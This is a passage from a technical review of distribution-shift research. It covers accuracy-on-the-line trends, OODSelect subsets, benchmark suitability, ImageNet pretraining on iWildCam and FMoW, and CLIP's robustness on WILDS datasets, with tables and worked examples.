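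The full-set correlations on Camelyon17 look much higher than Miller and colleagues' $R^2$ of 0.40, but the test data are different. The WILDS test hospital has 85,054 patches, while the two hospitals Salaudeen and colleagues test on have 129,838 and 146,722. Those sizes suggest that both are among the three hospitals in the WILDS training set, although Salaudeen and colleagues trained on neither. The models also differ. The rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.48 suggest that a few very weak or very strong models account for much of the high $r$.

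The result for hospital 5 is weaker than it looks for the same reason. In the subset of 60,000 patches, $r$ is −0.62 but the rank correlation is +0.28, so the negative $r$ probably comes from a minority of models. Salaudeen and colleagues say that rank correlations leave their conclusions unchanged. This holds for the X-rays and CivilComments, but at hospital 5 the rank correlation is −0.3 or lower at only three of the subset sizes they tried (250, 10,000 and 15,000 patches) and positive at most of the others.

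They also compared OODSelect with simpler ways to choose a subset. Random subsets mostly kept the positive correlation of the full set, especially at larger sizes. Small subsets of the most often misclassified examples usually had a correlation near zero, because nearly every model fails on them and so accuracy varies little between models. Subsets of the images whose CLIP features differ most from those of the ID images often had a positive correlation too. The reversal therefore does not come from taking a smaller sample or choosing the hardest or most unusual images.

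### Is such a search bound to succeed?

With tens of thousands of examples, a search can almost always find a subset where the trend slopes downward among the models used in the search. If that pattern were pure chance, it would disappear on models left out of the search, but on CivilComments the correlation among those models was −0.96.

The test models are not fully independent of the models used for the search, however. Many share an architecture and differ only in their settings, so a random split puts similar models on both sides. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with different model families for the search and the test, such as ResNets and vision transformers. The strength of the correlations changed, but their conclusions did not. Their example is the X-ray dataset, where the reversal is strongest, so it is less clear how well the weaker results on Camelyon17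 would hold. The search can also fail to find a large subset, as it did on PACS.

The size of a subset is harder to interpret than its correlation, because examples that every model gets right can make it larger without affecting the trend. Suppose that a test set has 1,000 examples of three kinds:

- Every model gets 600 of them right.
- On another 350, the share that a model gets right rises from 40% for the weakest model to 80% for the strongest.
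- On the last 50, the share falls from 60% to 40%.

Overall accuracy rises from 77% to 90%, but accuracy falls from 96.9% to 95.4% on the subset made up of the 600 easy examples and the 50 on which stronger models do worse. If accuracy on this subset falls steadily across the models in between, its correlation with overall accuracy is close to −1. The subset contains 65% of the test set, but the examples on which stronger models do worse make up only 5% of the test set.

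OODSelect minimises only the correlation for a given size, so it can produce subsets like this one. The 47% for CivilComments is therefore an upper limit on the harmful share of the half of the test set that contains the subset, and the true share may be far smaller. The slope of the trend within each subset would be more informative, because it measures how much accuracy the better models lose.

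Wrong test labels could also contribute. In a task with two classes, better models tend to score worse on mislabelled comments because their correct answers are marked wrong. The subsets of often misclassified examples only partly rule out label noise, although Salaudeen and colleagues argue that they do rule it out. Among the 2,500 to 10,000 most misclassified X-rays, the correlation was between −0.30 and −0.44, as expected if some of those labels were wrong. It is implausible that 47% of the comments have wrong labels, but a much smaller number, mixed with easy comments, could produce a falling trend.

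Running the same search on the ID test set would be a good additional control, because there too the weaker of two models is sometimes right where the stronger one is wrong, as Mania and Sra found on ImageNet. If the search found equally large reversed subsets in the ID data, the OOD subsets would not be evidence of harm from the change of domain. Salaudeen and colleagues report no such control.

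It would also help to know what the selected examples have in common. Searches for subsets of different sizes select many of the same examples, more than chance would predict. Patient records for the X-rays show modest but statistically significant differences between the subset and the full set. A category of other pleural conditions (those affecting the lining of the lungs) had a prevalence of 68% in the subset and 61% in the full set, and there were also differences by sex and race. The Camelyon17 patches have no such detailed records, so nobody knows what distinguishes the selected ones. CivilComments does record which demographic groups each comment mentions, so a similar comparison should be possible there.

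The evidence therefore supports the claim that the average can hide a reversed trend, but not that it usually hides a large one. In the preprint's abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive correlation "is often" an artifact of aggregation. In the conference version, they write that it "can be" one, which fits the evidence better.

### Should a benchmark show a line at all?

In theory, spurious correlations should hurt a model in new domains. Yet on many benchmarks, models with better ID accuracy also have better OOD accuracy, and ordinary training often gives the best OOD accuracy. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that most of these test sets lack the shifts that would make spurious correlations harmful, so they are unsuitable for measuring robustness to such correlations.

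Their paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. When these conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), gives one such condition, that the link between the spurious feature and the label must either reverse or become noisy enough in the new domain.

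An example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article about this research, helps to explain what "enough" means. A model trained on photos of cows on grass and camels on sand may learn to identify the animal by the background. Suppose that the animal's shape gives the right answer 80% of the time everywhere, while the background gives the right answer 90% of the time in the training domains and $q$% of the time in a new one. If a model relies on the background for a share $m$ of the photos and on shape for the rest, its accuracies in percent are

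$$\text{ID} = 80 + 10m, \qquad \text{OOD} = 80 + (q - 80)m.$$

The trend turns negative only when the background becomes less reliable than the shape. As $m$ goes from 0 to 1, ID accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. If $q$ is 85, OOD accuracy also rises, from 80% to 85%, so models with higher ID accuracy still do better in the new domain. If $q$ is 60, OOD accuracy falls from 80% to 60%.

Salaudeen and colleagues then audited widely used datasets from WILDS and from DomainBed, a similar collection that includes PACS. Most still showed accuracy on the line, which suggests they are poor tests of reliance on spurious features. The researchers list the few datasets that meet the conditions and recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, when building new ones.

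By this standard, FMoW is a poor test because its line is so tight, and average accuracy on CivilComments is a poor test too. The standard WILDS version of Camelyon17 is a better test, but the same dataset's Hospital 4 is a poor one in the OODSelect experiments, where the correlation is 0.99. So whether Camelyon17 is a good test can depend on the choice of test hospital and models.

The lack of a linear trend also doesn't by itself make a benchmark suitable. The older iWildCam split had no useful trend, probably because of duplicate photos, which are unrelated to spurious correlations in new domains. Models' results can also scatter when the test set has few independent slides. Sanyal and colleagues showed that noisy training labels and irrelevant features can turn the trend negative, so a negative trend has more than one possible explanation.

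A line does not prove that a shift is harmless, because the result depends on which models the researchers compare. In the cows and camels example with $q$ at 60, suppose every model relies on the background for half the photos. The models differ only in how well they recognise shapes, with accuracies from 60% to 80% on the other half. Their ID accuracies run from 75% to 85% and their OOD accuracies from 60% to 70%, so they form a perfect line 15 points below the diagonal. A model that relied only on shape, with 80% accuracy in both domains, would lie 15 points above that line. The test set would therefore be very good at detecting reliance on the background, even though every model trained so far was on the line.

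Teney and colleagues found falling trends on Camelyon17 only when they compared classifiers built on the same network. Auditing ordinary trained models can therefore show that those models follow a line, but it's weaker evidence that the dataset could never expose a spurious correlation.

### Is a correlation that helps on average a failure?

Some researchers would say that a feature is not spurious if it improves average accuracy in a new domain. Salaudeen and colleagues discuss this view in the OODSelect paper, citing Wenzel and colleagues. On this view, a rising line is a good sign, and a subset on which better models do worse is an expected drawback of using an imperfect model.

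Salaudeen and colleagues reply that the training and test data can share the same bias. For example, a link between occupation and gender may hold in every domain because the data all come from the same society. A model that relies on this link will have a good average score even though it does worse for people who do not fit the pattern.

Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on who is in the subset and how much harm the mistakes do. In the invented test set of 1,000 examples, the strongest model gets 140 more examples right than the weakest on the 350 where skill helps, and 10 fewer on the 50 where it hurts. Most users would choose the strongest model. But if those 50 examples were all patients with one serious condition, a hospital might reasonably choose another model, or use another test for those patients.

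The subset is much more useful if someone can identify its members before seeing the labels. OODSelect needs the correct answers and the results of many models to find a subset, so it can't tell a hospital which new patients are at risk. The WILDS groups for FMoW and CivilComments are known in advance, and on FMoW the trend is still positive in the worst region. The trend could still reverse within smaller groups, such as one type of building in one country, and Salaudeen and colleagues did not run OODSelect on FMoW or iWildCam.

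## Does pretraining on ImageNet lift fine-tuned models above the line?

Pretraining lifts fine-tuned networks above the line on iWildCam but not on FMoW. On both datasets, fine-tuned ImageNet networks do better than networks trained from scratch, in both old and new domains. On FMoW they stay on the line, so their effective robustness is about zero, while on iWildCam they form a separate, higher line. Nobody has fully explained the difference, although experiments that varied the pretraining data make some obvious explanations unlikely.

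### Fine-tuned networks on FMoW and iWildCam

On FMoW, Miller and colleagues found that pretraining moved networks up and to the right along the line, for all four combinations of average and worst-region accuracy on the two test sets. Moving along the line can be a large benefit. On the line that Baek and colleagues fitted, going from 50% to 60% ID accuracy adds 9.6 points on the later images with no effective robustness.

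The researchers found this surprising because a common explanation for the drop in new domains is that training on ID data biases a model towards patterns that work only on that data, and pretraining on other data might reduce this bias. They tested an extreme case on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes all have counterparts in ImageNet. ImageNet networks with no training on CIFAR-10 lay above the CIFAR-10 line and closer to the diagonal, but ImageNet networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 lay on the line. On this dataset, fine-tuning seems to remove any effective robustness the pretrained networks had.

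On iWildCam, under a similar procedure, the fine-tuned networks fell above the line for networks trained from scratch. Ramanujan and colleagues reproduced both lines two years later, but the replication is not fully independent because the two groups share a researcher.

Fine-tuned networks trained with some weight decay also seemed to lie above the line formed by those trained with none. But the networks with the best macro F1, both ID and OOD, used no weight decay, so choosing a network for its effective robustness could lead to worse performance on new cameras. For networks trained from scratch, the error in macro F1 was too large for Miller and colleagues to tell whether weight decay mattered.

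That error could also exaggerate the gap between the two lines, because noise in the ID scores flattens a fitted line. Ramanujan and colleagues partly avoided this problem by fine-tuning pretrained networks for different numbers of epochs, which gave a wide range of scores, and they still found the gap.

### The conjecture about camera viewpoints

Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet teaches networks to ignore some differences that the iWildCam training photos do not cover. ImageNet shows objects from many angles, while each camera trap has one fixed view. Learning to recognise objects from many angles may help a network cope with a new camera. Satellite images are all taken from directly above, so this ability would be of little use on FMoW. The researchers also list lighting, pose and background as possibilities.

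Nobody seems to have tested the viewpoint explanation directly. The closest test is in *Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020), and it concerns an object's position in the image. The researchers trained two copies of a network on images in which every object appeared in the same place, then tested both with the objects elsewhere. The copy pretrained on ImageNet still recognised the objects with high accuracy, but the one that started from random weights did not. So a network can keep an ability from pretraining even when the fine-tuning data don't require it. The experiment doesn't show whether the same holds for camera angles in iWildCam.

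Background is a strong rival explanation. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) compares classifiers trained on whole camera-trap photos with ones trained on crops around the animal. At new locations, accuracy dropped by roughly 30% with whole photos and around 15% with crops. About half of the drop on that dataset therefore seems to come from the surroundings, and the rest could come from the viewpoint, lighting or mix of species. These results help explain why accuracy drops, but they don't show which part of the drop pretraining prevents.

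### Changing the pretraining data

If pretraining works by teaching networks to ignore irrelevant differences, the content of the pretraining data should matter. Ramanujan and colleagues examined this by pretraining standard architectures such as ResNet, DenseNet and AlexNet on many versions of ImageNet and other datasets. They then fine-tuned each network on iWildCam and fitted a separate line for each pretraining dataset. They report the results as fitted lines with confidence bands, so the order of the lines is clearer than the number of points between them.

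Another pretraining source is iNaturalist, a collection of 579,184 expert-labelled photos of 5,089 kinds of animals, plants and other organisms. The table compares each version's line with the lines for full ImageNet pretraining and training from scratch.

| What the researchers changed | Versions | Result on iWildCam |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | Random subsets of ImageNet and iNaturalist, down to 5,000 images | Fewer images gave a lower line; 25,000 were still clearly better than training from scratch, and 5,000 were about the same as scratch |
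| Number of labels for the same images | ImageNet's 1,000 classes merged into 232, 85, 37, 17 or 5 | Slightly lower at 232, no further fall at 85 or 37, lower again at 17, and still well above scratch at 5 |
| Kind of class | Only ImageNet's animals, or only its objects, about 600,000 images each | About the same line |
| More classes or more images per class | A fixed total of 60,000 or 300,000 images | No difference |
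| Spread within each class | Photos from 4, 8 or 12 narrower classes in each broad class, with the total fixed | No difference |
| Source of natural photos | ImageNet or iNaturalist | About the same line |
| Synthetic images | Fractal patterns, or images from the generator Stable Diffusion | Fractals were much worse than photos but better than scratch; generated images matched photos at 150,000 and were slightly worse at about 1.2 million |

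The result for animals and objects is the most surprising, because iWildCam is a task about animals. Networks pretrained on animals had slightly higher macro F1, but no more effective robustness than networks pretrained on vehicles, tools and furniture. Some object photos also contain animals, so the researchers checked 20,000 ImageNet photos with multiple labels and found both animals and objects in only 1.1% of them. That would be several thousand of the 600,000 photos in the object set, and pretraining on 5,000 photos had made no difference, so these animals probably do not explain the result.

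Ramanujan and colleagues conclude that the amount of data matters most. However, they pretrained every network for 90 epochs, so the networks with less data also had less training. A network pretrained on 5,000 images processes 450,000 images, counting repeats, compared with about 115 million for one pretrained on full ImageNet. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a small dataset would help more if the network trained on it for longer.

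More pretraining data may also stop helping at larger scales. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) reports that, with ordinary fine-tuning, networks pretrained on the largest collections of web images were less robust than those pretrained on smaller collections. That study does not use iWildCam, and its smallest pretraining datasets are roughly as large as the largest in the ImageNet experiments, so both results can be true.

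The viewpoint conjecture alone does not easily explain the fractal result, since fractal patterns have no camera angle, animals or scenery, yet pretraining on them still gave some effective robustness. The result also fits poorly with the Gaussian model, in which pretraining helps only if the extra data contain information about the particular shift. Perhaps any varied set of images teaches a network some generally useful features, and natural photos add others that matter more, which could include features related to angle, lighting and background.

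The findings above all come from iWildCam, and they are not general rules about pretraining. The researchers also fine-tuned networks on one visual style in DomainNet and tested them on each of the others. For most pairs of styles, pretraining on ImageNet did not produce a separate line. The clear exception was training on infographics and testing on sketches. For that pair, merging the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 232 removed almost all of the gain, whereas on iWildCam it removed very little. Pretraining on subsets of 25,000 to 150,000 images gave about the same small gain at every size, far below that of full ImageNet.

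### Extrapolation and bias

In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argue that pretraining can help with extrapolation but not with bias in the training data. A model has to extrapolate when the new data contain something the training data lack, such as photos taken at night when all the training photos were taken by day. The training data are biased if, for instance, most cats in them are indoors and most dogs outdoors. The model then fails when these proportions change, even though every combination appeared in training.

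Their reasoning starts from logistic regression, a linear classifier with weights $w$. Suppose that the training inputs vary only within a subspace $W$, meaning that some directions of the input space never occur. If training starts from the weights $w_{\text{init}}$ and uses gradient descent with a suitable step size, it ends at

$$\hat{w} = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \text{proj}_{W^\perp} w_{\text{init}}.$$

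The first term lies within $W$ and depends only on the training data. The second is the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to $W$. Each training step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights. These inputs all lie in $W$, so training never changes the perpendicular part. Within $W$, the loss has a single lowest point, which training reaches from any starting weights.

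In an invented example, a classifier's first input feature measures how much an animal looks like a cat, and its second measures how dark the photo is. Training sets the first weight to 2. The second feature is 0 in every training photo, so its weight keeps its starting value, which is −1.5 for a random start and 0 for a pretrained network that has learned to ignore darkness. The two classifiers give the same score to every daytime photo. For a cat at night with features 0.5 and 1, the randomly started classifier's score is $2 \times 0.5 - 1.5 = -0.5$, so it answers "not a cat". The pretrained one's score is 1, so it correctly answers "cat".

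The theorem leaves out weight decay, but the same example suggests that it could have part of the effect of pretraining, because it would shrink the second weight towards zero at every step. This might be related to the higher position of the iWildCam networks with weight decay, though that is a guess.

The theorem applies to linear classifiers whose loss has a minimum, which excludes training data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. Deep networks also change their features during training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore tested the idea on altered versions of ImageNet. Two of the shifts required no extrapolation:

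- In the first, half of the training images had a colour tint specific to their class and the other half had a random tint. All test images had a random tint.
- In the second, half of the classes were rare in training and common in testing, and the other half the reverse.

In the other two shifts, the test images had random tints or were upside down, neither of which occurred in training. Fine-tuned networks had substantial effective robustness on these two shifts and almost none on the first two. The exception was a version of the first shift in which 90% of training images had the class-specific tint. Pretrained networks had some effective robustness there, probably because images with other tints were so rare in training that the task was close to extrapolation. The boundary between the two kinds of failure is therefore not sharp.

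The baseline for these tests was limited because, to save computation, the researchers trained one architecture and tested it after different epochs instead of training many different models.

The pattern on natural shifts is similar. The researchers compared 55 pretrained and fine-tuned networks with a line fitted to 78 networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. On ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet, no pretrained network had more than 1.8 points of effective robustness, even though the largest had a billion weights and had been trained on two billion captioned images. On ImageNet Sketch, which consists of drawings, some had much more.

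They also trained a classifier to separate ImageNet photos from each test set and used it to pick out the test images that could plausibly have come from ImageNet. On ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions), effective robustness was much higher on the rest than on these. This held when they reweighted the images to make the two groups equally difficult. But only 162 of about 51,000 sketches passed as ImageNet images, so the sketch result for that group is imprecise. An accuracy near 50% on 162 images has a standard error of about 4 points.

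If pretraining cannot remove bias, we have to remove it by choosing the right fine-tuning data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues showed this with a dataset of celebrity photos in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. A CLIP network fine-tuned on the whole dataset to recognise blond hair was barely above the line for the worst group. Fine-tuning the same network on just 64 photos of women, half of them copies with edited hair colour, gave high accuracy and effective robustness.

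### Does this account fit the WILDS results?

iWildCam fits easily, since a new camera brings a new background, angle and lighting. But it is not a strong test of the account, because bias and extrapolation are hard to separate there. If one training camera mostly photographs zebras, a network may learn to associate its background with zebras, which is a bias in the training data. At a new camera that background is gone, so the network must also extrapolate. Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran no iWildCam experiment.

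FMoW is harder to fit into this account. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe it as requiring both extrapolation to later years and consistent performance across regions, some of which are rare in the training data. Pretraining should therefore help with the later years, yet the ImageNet networks of Miller and colleagues stayed on the line. One possible explanation is that most of the drop comes from differences between regions. Another is that photos of everyday objects may not teach a network anything about how land use looks in later years. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also mention earlier work that lists extrapolation across time among the failures that pretraining is unlikely to fix.

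Their own FMoW experiment gave a different result. They fit the baseline line to 100 ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch on 25% to 100% of the training set, using worst-region accuracy as the OOD score. A CLIP-pretrained ResNet-50 lay somewhat above this line after fine-tuning. Unlike the 2021 study, this experiment used pretraining data other than ImageNet and fine-tuned by training a linear probe first and then all the weights. Its baseline also covers one architecture instead of a wide range of models. Any of these differences could explain why the two groups disagree.

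In the same experiment, they retrained only the last layer of each network on data in which every region counted equally, a method meant to remove bias. This also gave some effective robustness, and combining it with pretraining gave the most. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different images, which the researchers take as evidence that pretraining and the removal of bias address different failures. But the retraining used the OOD validation set, whose images date from 2013 to 2016, so it also gave the networks labelled examples from later years. Part of its benefit may therefore be better extrapolation.

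Camelyon17 cannot test the account in terms of effective robustness, because it has no usable line, and ImageNet pretraining did not create one. The shift looks like extrapolation, since the fifth hospital used a make of scanner that was not in the training data. The large drop in error that Galstyan and colleagues got from frozen ImageNet features is therefore expected under the account. However, the performance of the fine-tuned networks in the 2021 study was hard to predict, so the benefit is not guaranteed.

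The claim is best read as ruling out gains from pretraining where the shift consists only of a bias, not as predicting a gain whenever the new data look unfamiliar. On DomainNet, moving between visual styles is plainly extrapolation, yet ImageNet pretraining gave a separate line for few pairs of styles. A more precise test on WILDS would separate the familiar-looking test photos from the unfamiliar ones, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did for ImageNet, and measure effective robustness on each part. If the account is right, the iWildCam gain should come almost entirely from the unfamiliar photos.

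### Follow-ups from 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat the comparison between pretraining and training from scratch on iWildCam or FMoW. The closest recent work studies the same question with other satellite and camera-trap images.

A mismatch between everyday photos and satellite images is probably not the whole reason why ImageNet networks stay on the FMoW line. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) measured the effective robustness of models pretrained on satellite data under several kinds of shift. No model was best throughout, and with full fine-tuning none of the top three ranked first on more than two shifts. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the eight satellite-pretrained models in *EarthShift* were no more robust to new places, sensors and periods than models pretrained on ImageNet or trained with labels alone, and all of them lost roughly 15 to 20 percent.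 In its own tests with corrupted images, *Beyond Accuracy* found satellite-pretrained models slightly less accurate than general-purpose ones, by a margin that varied between datasets.

*Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) compares pretraining on ImageNet with pretraining on Snapshot Serengeti, a set of camera-trap photos closer in style and content to the test images. Networks pretrained on ImageNet were more accurate, and pretraining on both datasets gave no further gain. This agrees with the finding that animal photos have no special advantage, but it does not show that ImageNet gives more effective robustness, because the comparison is about accuracy.

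*Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) describes fine-tuning existing wildlife classifiers on photos from the United Kingdom. Training on 4,270 image crops gave an OOD macro F1 of 0.838, and training on all 42,719 gave 0.839. Starting from a newer pretrained network raised the score by 0.008 with the small set and 0.018 with the full one, while the standard deviation between seeds was under 0.01. The choice of starting network made no difference on the part of the test set from sites absent from training. Better pretraining can therefore raise the average OOD score without improving performance at new locations, which is what iWildCam measures.

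## Do CLIP and other large pretrained models sit above the line, as they do on ImageNet variants?

CLIP does not show the same advantage on WILDS. On variants of ImageNet, zero-shot CLIP is far more accurate than the line fitted to ordinary ImageNet models predicts. On FMoW, a linear probe on CLIP's features stays near the line. On iWildCam, zero-shot CLIP lies above a line but recognises so few animals that this has little practical value, and on Camelyon17 it is about as accurate as chance. This is probably because CLIP learned from web images, which probably include few satellite photos or tissue slides.

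### CLIP on the ImageNet variants

Before CLIP, very little lifted a model above the ImageNet line. Most of the robustness techniques that Taori and colleagues tested failed to do so on new test sets such as ImageNetV2. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50 (76% on ImageNet), the main exceptions had trained on much more data than the standard ImageNet training set, though some models trained on extra data stayed on the line.

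OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, but OpenAI's CLIP models lose only about 6, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). Miller and colleagues plotted the accuracy of two CLIP models, each with about 60% accuracy on ImageNet, on seven shifted test sets, and both were clearly above the line on all seven.

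### Why CLIP does well there

Fang and colleagues considered five differences between CLIP and an ordinary ImageNet classifier that could each explain CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss. This loss trains the model to give an image and its caption similar features, and mismatched pairs different ones.

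To isolate the effect of captions, they needed images with both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training photos. They trained CLIP models on the photos with this text, and ordinary classifiers on the same photos with their class labels. Both followed roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP models. Starting the CLIP training with OpenAI's text encoder, which had already learned from all 400 million captions, raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

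The models in this experiment were weak. The best one trained on the Flickr text had 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 24.0% on ImageNetV2. Fang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which they removed the text from YFCC, a dataset of about 15 million captioned photos that does make CLIP robust. They started from a network pretrained on the photos alone, with a method that teaches it to give two distorted copies of a photo similar features. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million photos whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class.

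This network had 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the photos and captions had 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, so a model trained on YFCC can match the effective robustness of CLIP trained on the same data with almost no use of language.

The other explanations didn't account for CLIP's robustness either. More than a hundred combinations of prompts and class names changed CLIP's accuracy a lot, but they affected its effective robustness in the same way as mixing in random guesses. Training on ImageNet photos with three contrastive methods gave little or no effective robustness. On the number of training images, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier experiments in which training on random subsets of a dataset moved models along the line.

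The remaining explanation is the kind of images used for training. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust because its training images are more diverse, and that captions help only indirectly, by making it easy to collect such images without labelling them. Models trained on YFCC were consistently above those trained on ImageNet, which is strong evidence that the images matter. The evidence for diversity in particular is weaker, because the experiments compare whole datasets without varying diversity alone.

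If CLIP's robustness comes from the web images it was trained on, CLIP should help in a new domain only when those images cover the relevant kind of variation. WILDS is a good test of this because its images are very unlike typical web photos.

### Linear probes on FMoW

Miller and colleagues trained linear probes on CLIP's features for both CIFAR-10 and FMoW. On CIFAR-10, the probes lay above the line, especially the one trained on the more accurate of the two CLIP models, so linear probing alone does not remove CLIP's effective robustness. On FMoW, the probes did not deviate significantly from the line.

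The researchers suggest this is because the web images contain far more of the objects in CIFAR-10, such as cats and trucks, than of anything useful for classifying satellite images. This explanation agrees with the findings on ImageNet and with the Gaussian model's predictions about extra data, but the researchers did not test it. One could test it by adding satellite images to an open collection of captioned images, training CLIP models with and without them, and comparing the models' probes on FMoW.

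The FMoW result appears only in a scatter plot, without scores, so a deviation of one or two percentage points from the line is possible. It also covers only one way of using CLIP. The fine-tuned CLIP network that Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested was somewhat above their FMoW line. Neither group reports zero-shot results on FMoW.

### Scores on iWildCam and Camelyon17

The most useful scores for the other two datasets come from Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*. They studied robustness when only a few thousand labelled images are available, but they also tested zero-shot CLIP. They used a ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, a medium-sized vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of small patches.

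They tested it in two ways. The zero-shot version chose between written descriptions of the classes, such as "a photo of a tumor patch". The other version was a classifier trained on the frozen features with few labels:

- On ImageNet, they used 1, 5 or about 13 images per class.
- On iWildCam, they used 1%, 10% or 20% of the training set, which is 1,370 to 25,931 photos.
- On Camelyon17, they used 1,500, 7,500 or 15,000 patches for each of the two classes.

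In the table, the scores for these classifiers are averages over the three amounts of data. Their predicted values are approximate because they come from putting the average ID score into the line. The OOD score for ImageNet is the average over five shifted test sets. All numbers are rounded percentages, except the last column, which is in rounded points.

| Dataset | How CLIP was used | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | OOD accuracy the line predicts | Effective robustness |
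|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Zero-shot | 67.9 | 57.4 | 27.1 | +30.3 |
| ImageNet | Frozen features, few labels | 50.8 | 27.5 | 17.0 | about +10 |
| iWildCam | Zero-shot | 9.7 | 16.8 | 8.4 | +8.5 |
| iWildCam | Frozen features, few labels | 23.8 | 19.1 | 18.4 | about +1 |
| Camelyon17 | Zero-shot | 50.5 | 51.6 | 66.2 | −14.6 |
| Camelyon17 | Frozen features, few labels | 84.9 | 77.3 | 77.3 | about 0 |

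Singh and colleagues fitted these lines to models pretrained on ImageNet, so they differ from the baseline lines in earlier sections. Effective robustness here means a higher OOD score than an ImageNet-pretrained model with the same ID score. A value near zero means that CLIP's features are about as good as ImageNet features. They could still be better than no pretraining, since ImageNet pretraining already lifts models above the from-scratch line on iWildCam.

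The scores also use WILDS's validation sets, which are smaller than the test sets. For Camelyon17, the OOD patches therefore come from the fourth hospital, which is usually easier than the fifth. On iWildCam, the metric is accuracy averaged over species rather than macro F1.

The line for iWildCam fits well, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. In the form that Singh and colleagues give, it is

$$\text{logit(OOD accuracy)} \approx 0.850\,\text{logit(ID accuracy)} - 0.496.$$

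Zero-shot CLIP has 9.67% ID accuracy, which is −2.23 on the logit scale. The line maps this to −2.40, or 8.4% OOD accuracy. CLIP's actual OOD accuracy is 16.8%, so it has 8.5 points of effective robustness. But a classifier this inaccurate would be of little use at a new camera. An ImageNet-pretrained network of the same size, fine-tuned on all the labels, has 40.0% OOD accuracy.

CLIP's accuracy was also higher on the new cameras than on the old ones. CLIP was not trained on iWildCam, so it had no advantage on the old cameras, and the difference probably reflects which species appear in each set and how hard their photos are to classify.

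Once the classifier was trained on iWildCam labels, the effective robustness shrank to about one point. Standard models at this accuracy typically fall about 2 points from the line, so there is no good evidence that frozen CLIP features are more robust than ImageNet features on iWildCam.

The Camelyon17 line has an $R^2$ of only 0.50 and is unsuitable for judging a zero-shot model. It predicts 66% OOD accuracy at 50% ID accuracy, but this is an extrapolation, because the standard models used to fit the line are far more accurate than chance. Random guessing would have an effective robustness of −16 points. CLIP's −14.6 therefore shows that this CLIP model, with this prompt, could not recognise tumours at any hospital, not that its accuracy drops at a new one.

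On ImageNet, by contrast, the gains are large and consistent. Zero-shot CLIP was 10.8 points more accurate on the shifted test sets than an ImageNet-pretrained network trained on all the labels. Training a classifier on a few labelled images reduced CLIP's accuracy and removed about two-thirds of its effective robustness, even though the image features did not change.

### How many labels is zero-shot CLIP worth?

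A team with few labels has to choose between training on them and using a zero-shot model. Singh and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with a classifier trained on frozen features from MSN, a network of the same size pretrained on unlabeled ImageNet photos. The table gives the difference in OOD accuracy in percentage points, and positive numbers mean zero-shot CLIP was better.

| Amount of labelled data for MSN | ImageNet | iWildCam | Camelyon17 |
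|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | +38.7 | +2.6 | −27.4 |
| Middle | +33.2 | −4.5 | −27.4 |
| Largest of the three | +31.8 | −6.6 | −25.8 |

On iWildCam, zero-shot CLIP was slightly better than a classifier trained on 1,370 photos and clearly worse than one trained on 12,973. On Camelyon17, a classifier trained on the smallest set, 3,000 patches, was much better than zero-shot CLIP. On ImageNet, none of the classifiers trained in the few-label experiments came close to zero-shot CLIP.

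They also compared CLIP's frozen features with those of four other networks of the same size. Two were trained with class labels, one on ImageNet and the other on ImageNet-21k, a larger version with about 21,000 classes. The other two, MSN and DINO, were trained on ImageNet photos without labels. Each cell gives ID accuracy, then OOD accuracy, in percent, averaged over the three amounts of data.

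| Pretraining | ImageNet | iWildCam | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.8 / 27.5 | 23.8 / 19.1 | 84.9 / 77.3 |
| ImageNet-21k, with labels | Not tested | 16.8 / 16.9 | 85.2 / 81.1 |
| ImageNet, with labels | Not tested | 22.3 / 18.6 | 83.4 / 83.2 |
| MSN, without labels | 61.4 / 22.8 | 24.8 / 19.7 | 86.4 / 78.8 |
| DINO, without labels | 56.7 / 22.0 | 27.4 / 19.8 | 86.9 / 84.3 |

CLIP had the best OOD accuracy on the ImageNet variants and the worst on Camelyon17, where DINO was 7 points better. DINO had the highest scores on iWildCam, but its lead over CLIP shrank from 3.7 points on the old cameras to 0.7 on the new ones.

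Singh and colleagues conclude that no pretrained model is best on every dataset. Their results support this, although some of the differences between models are very small. On iWildCam, four MSN and DINO networks of two sizes had OOD accuracies between 19.7% and 20.0%. In related experiments on that dataset, the standard deviation across two runs of the same method was as high as 1.8 points, so the order of these four could easily be chance. The differences on Camelyon17 are larger, and the smaller DINO network did best, with 85.1%.

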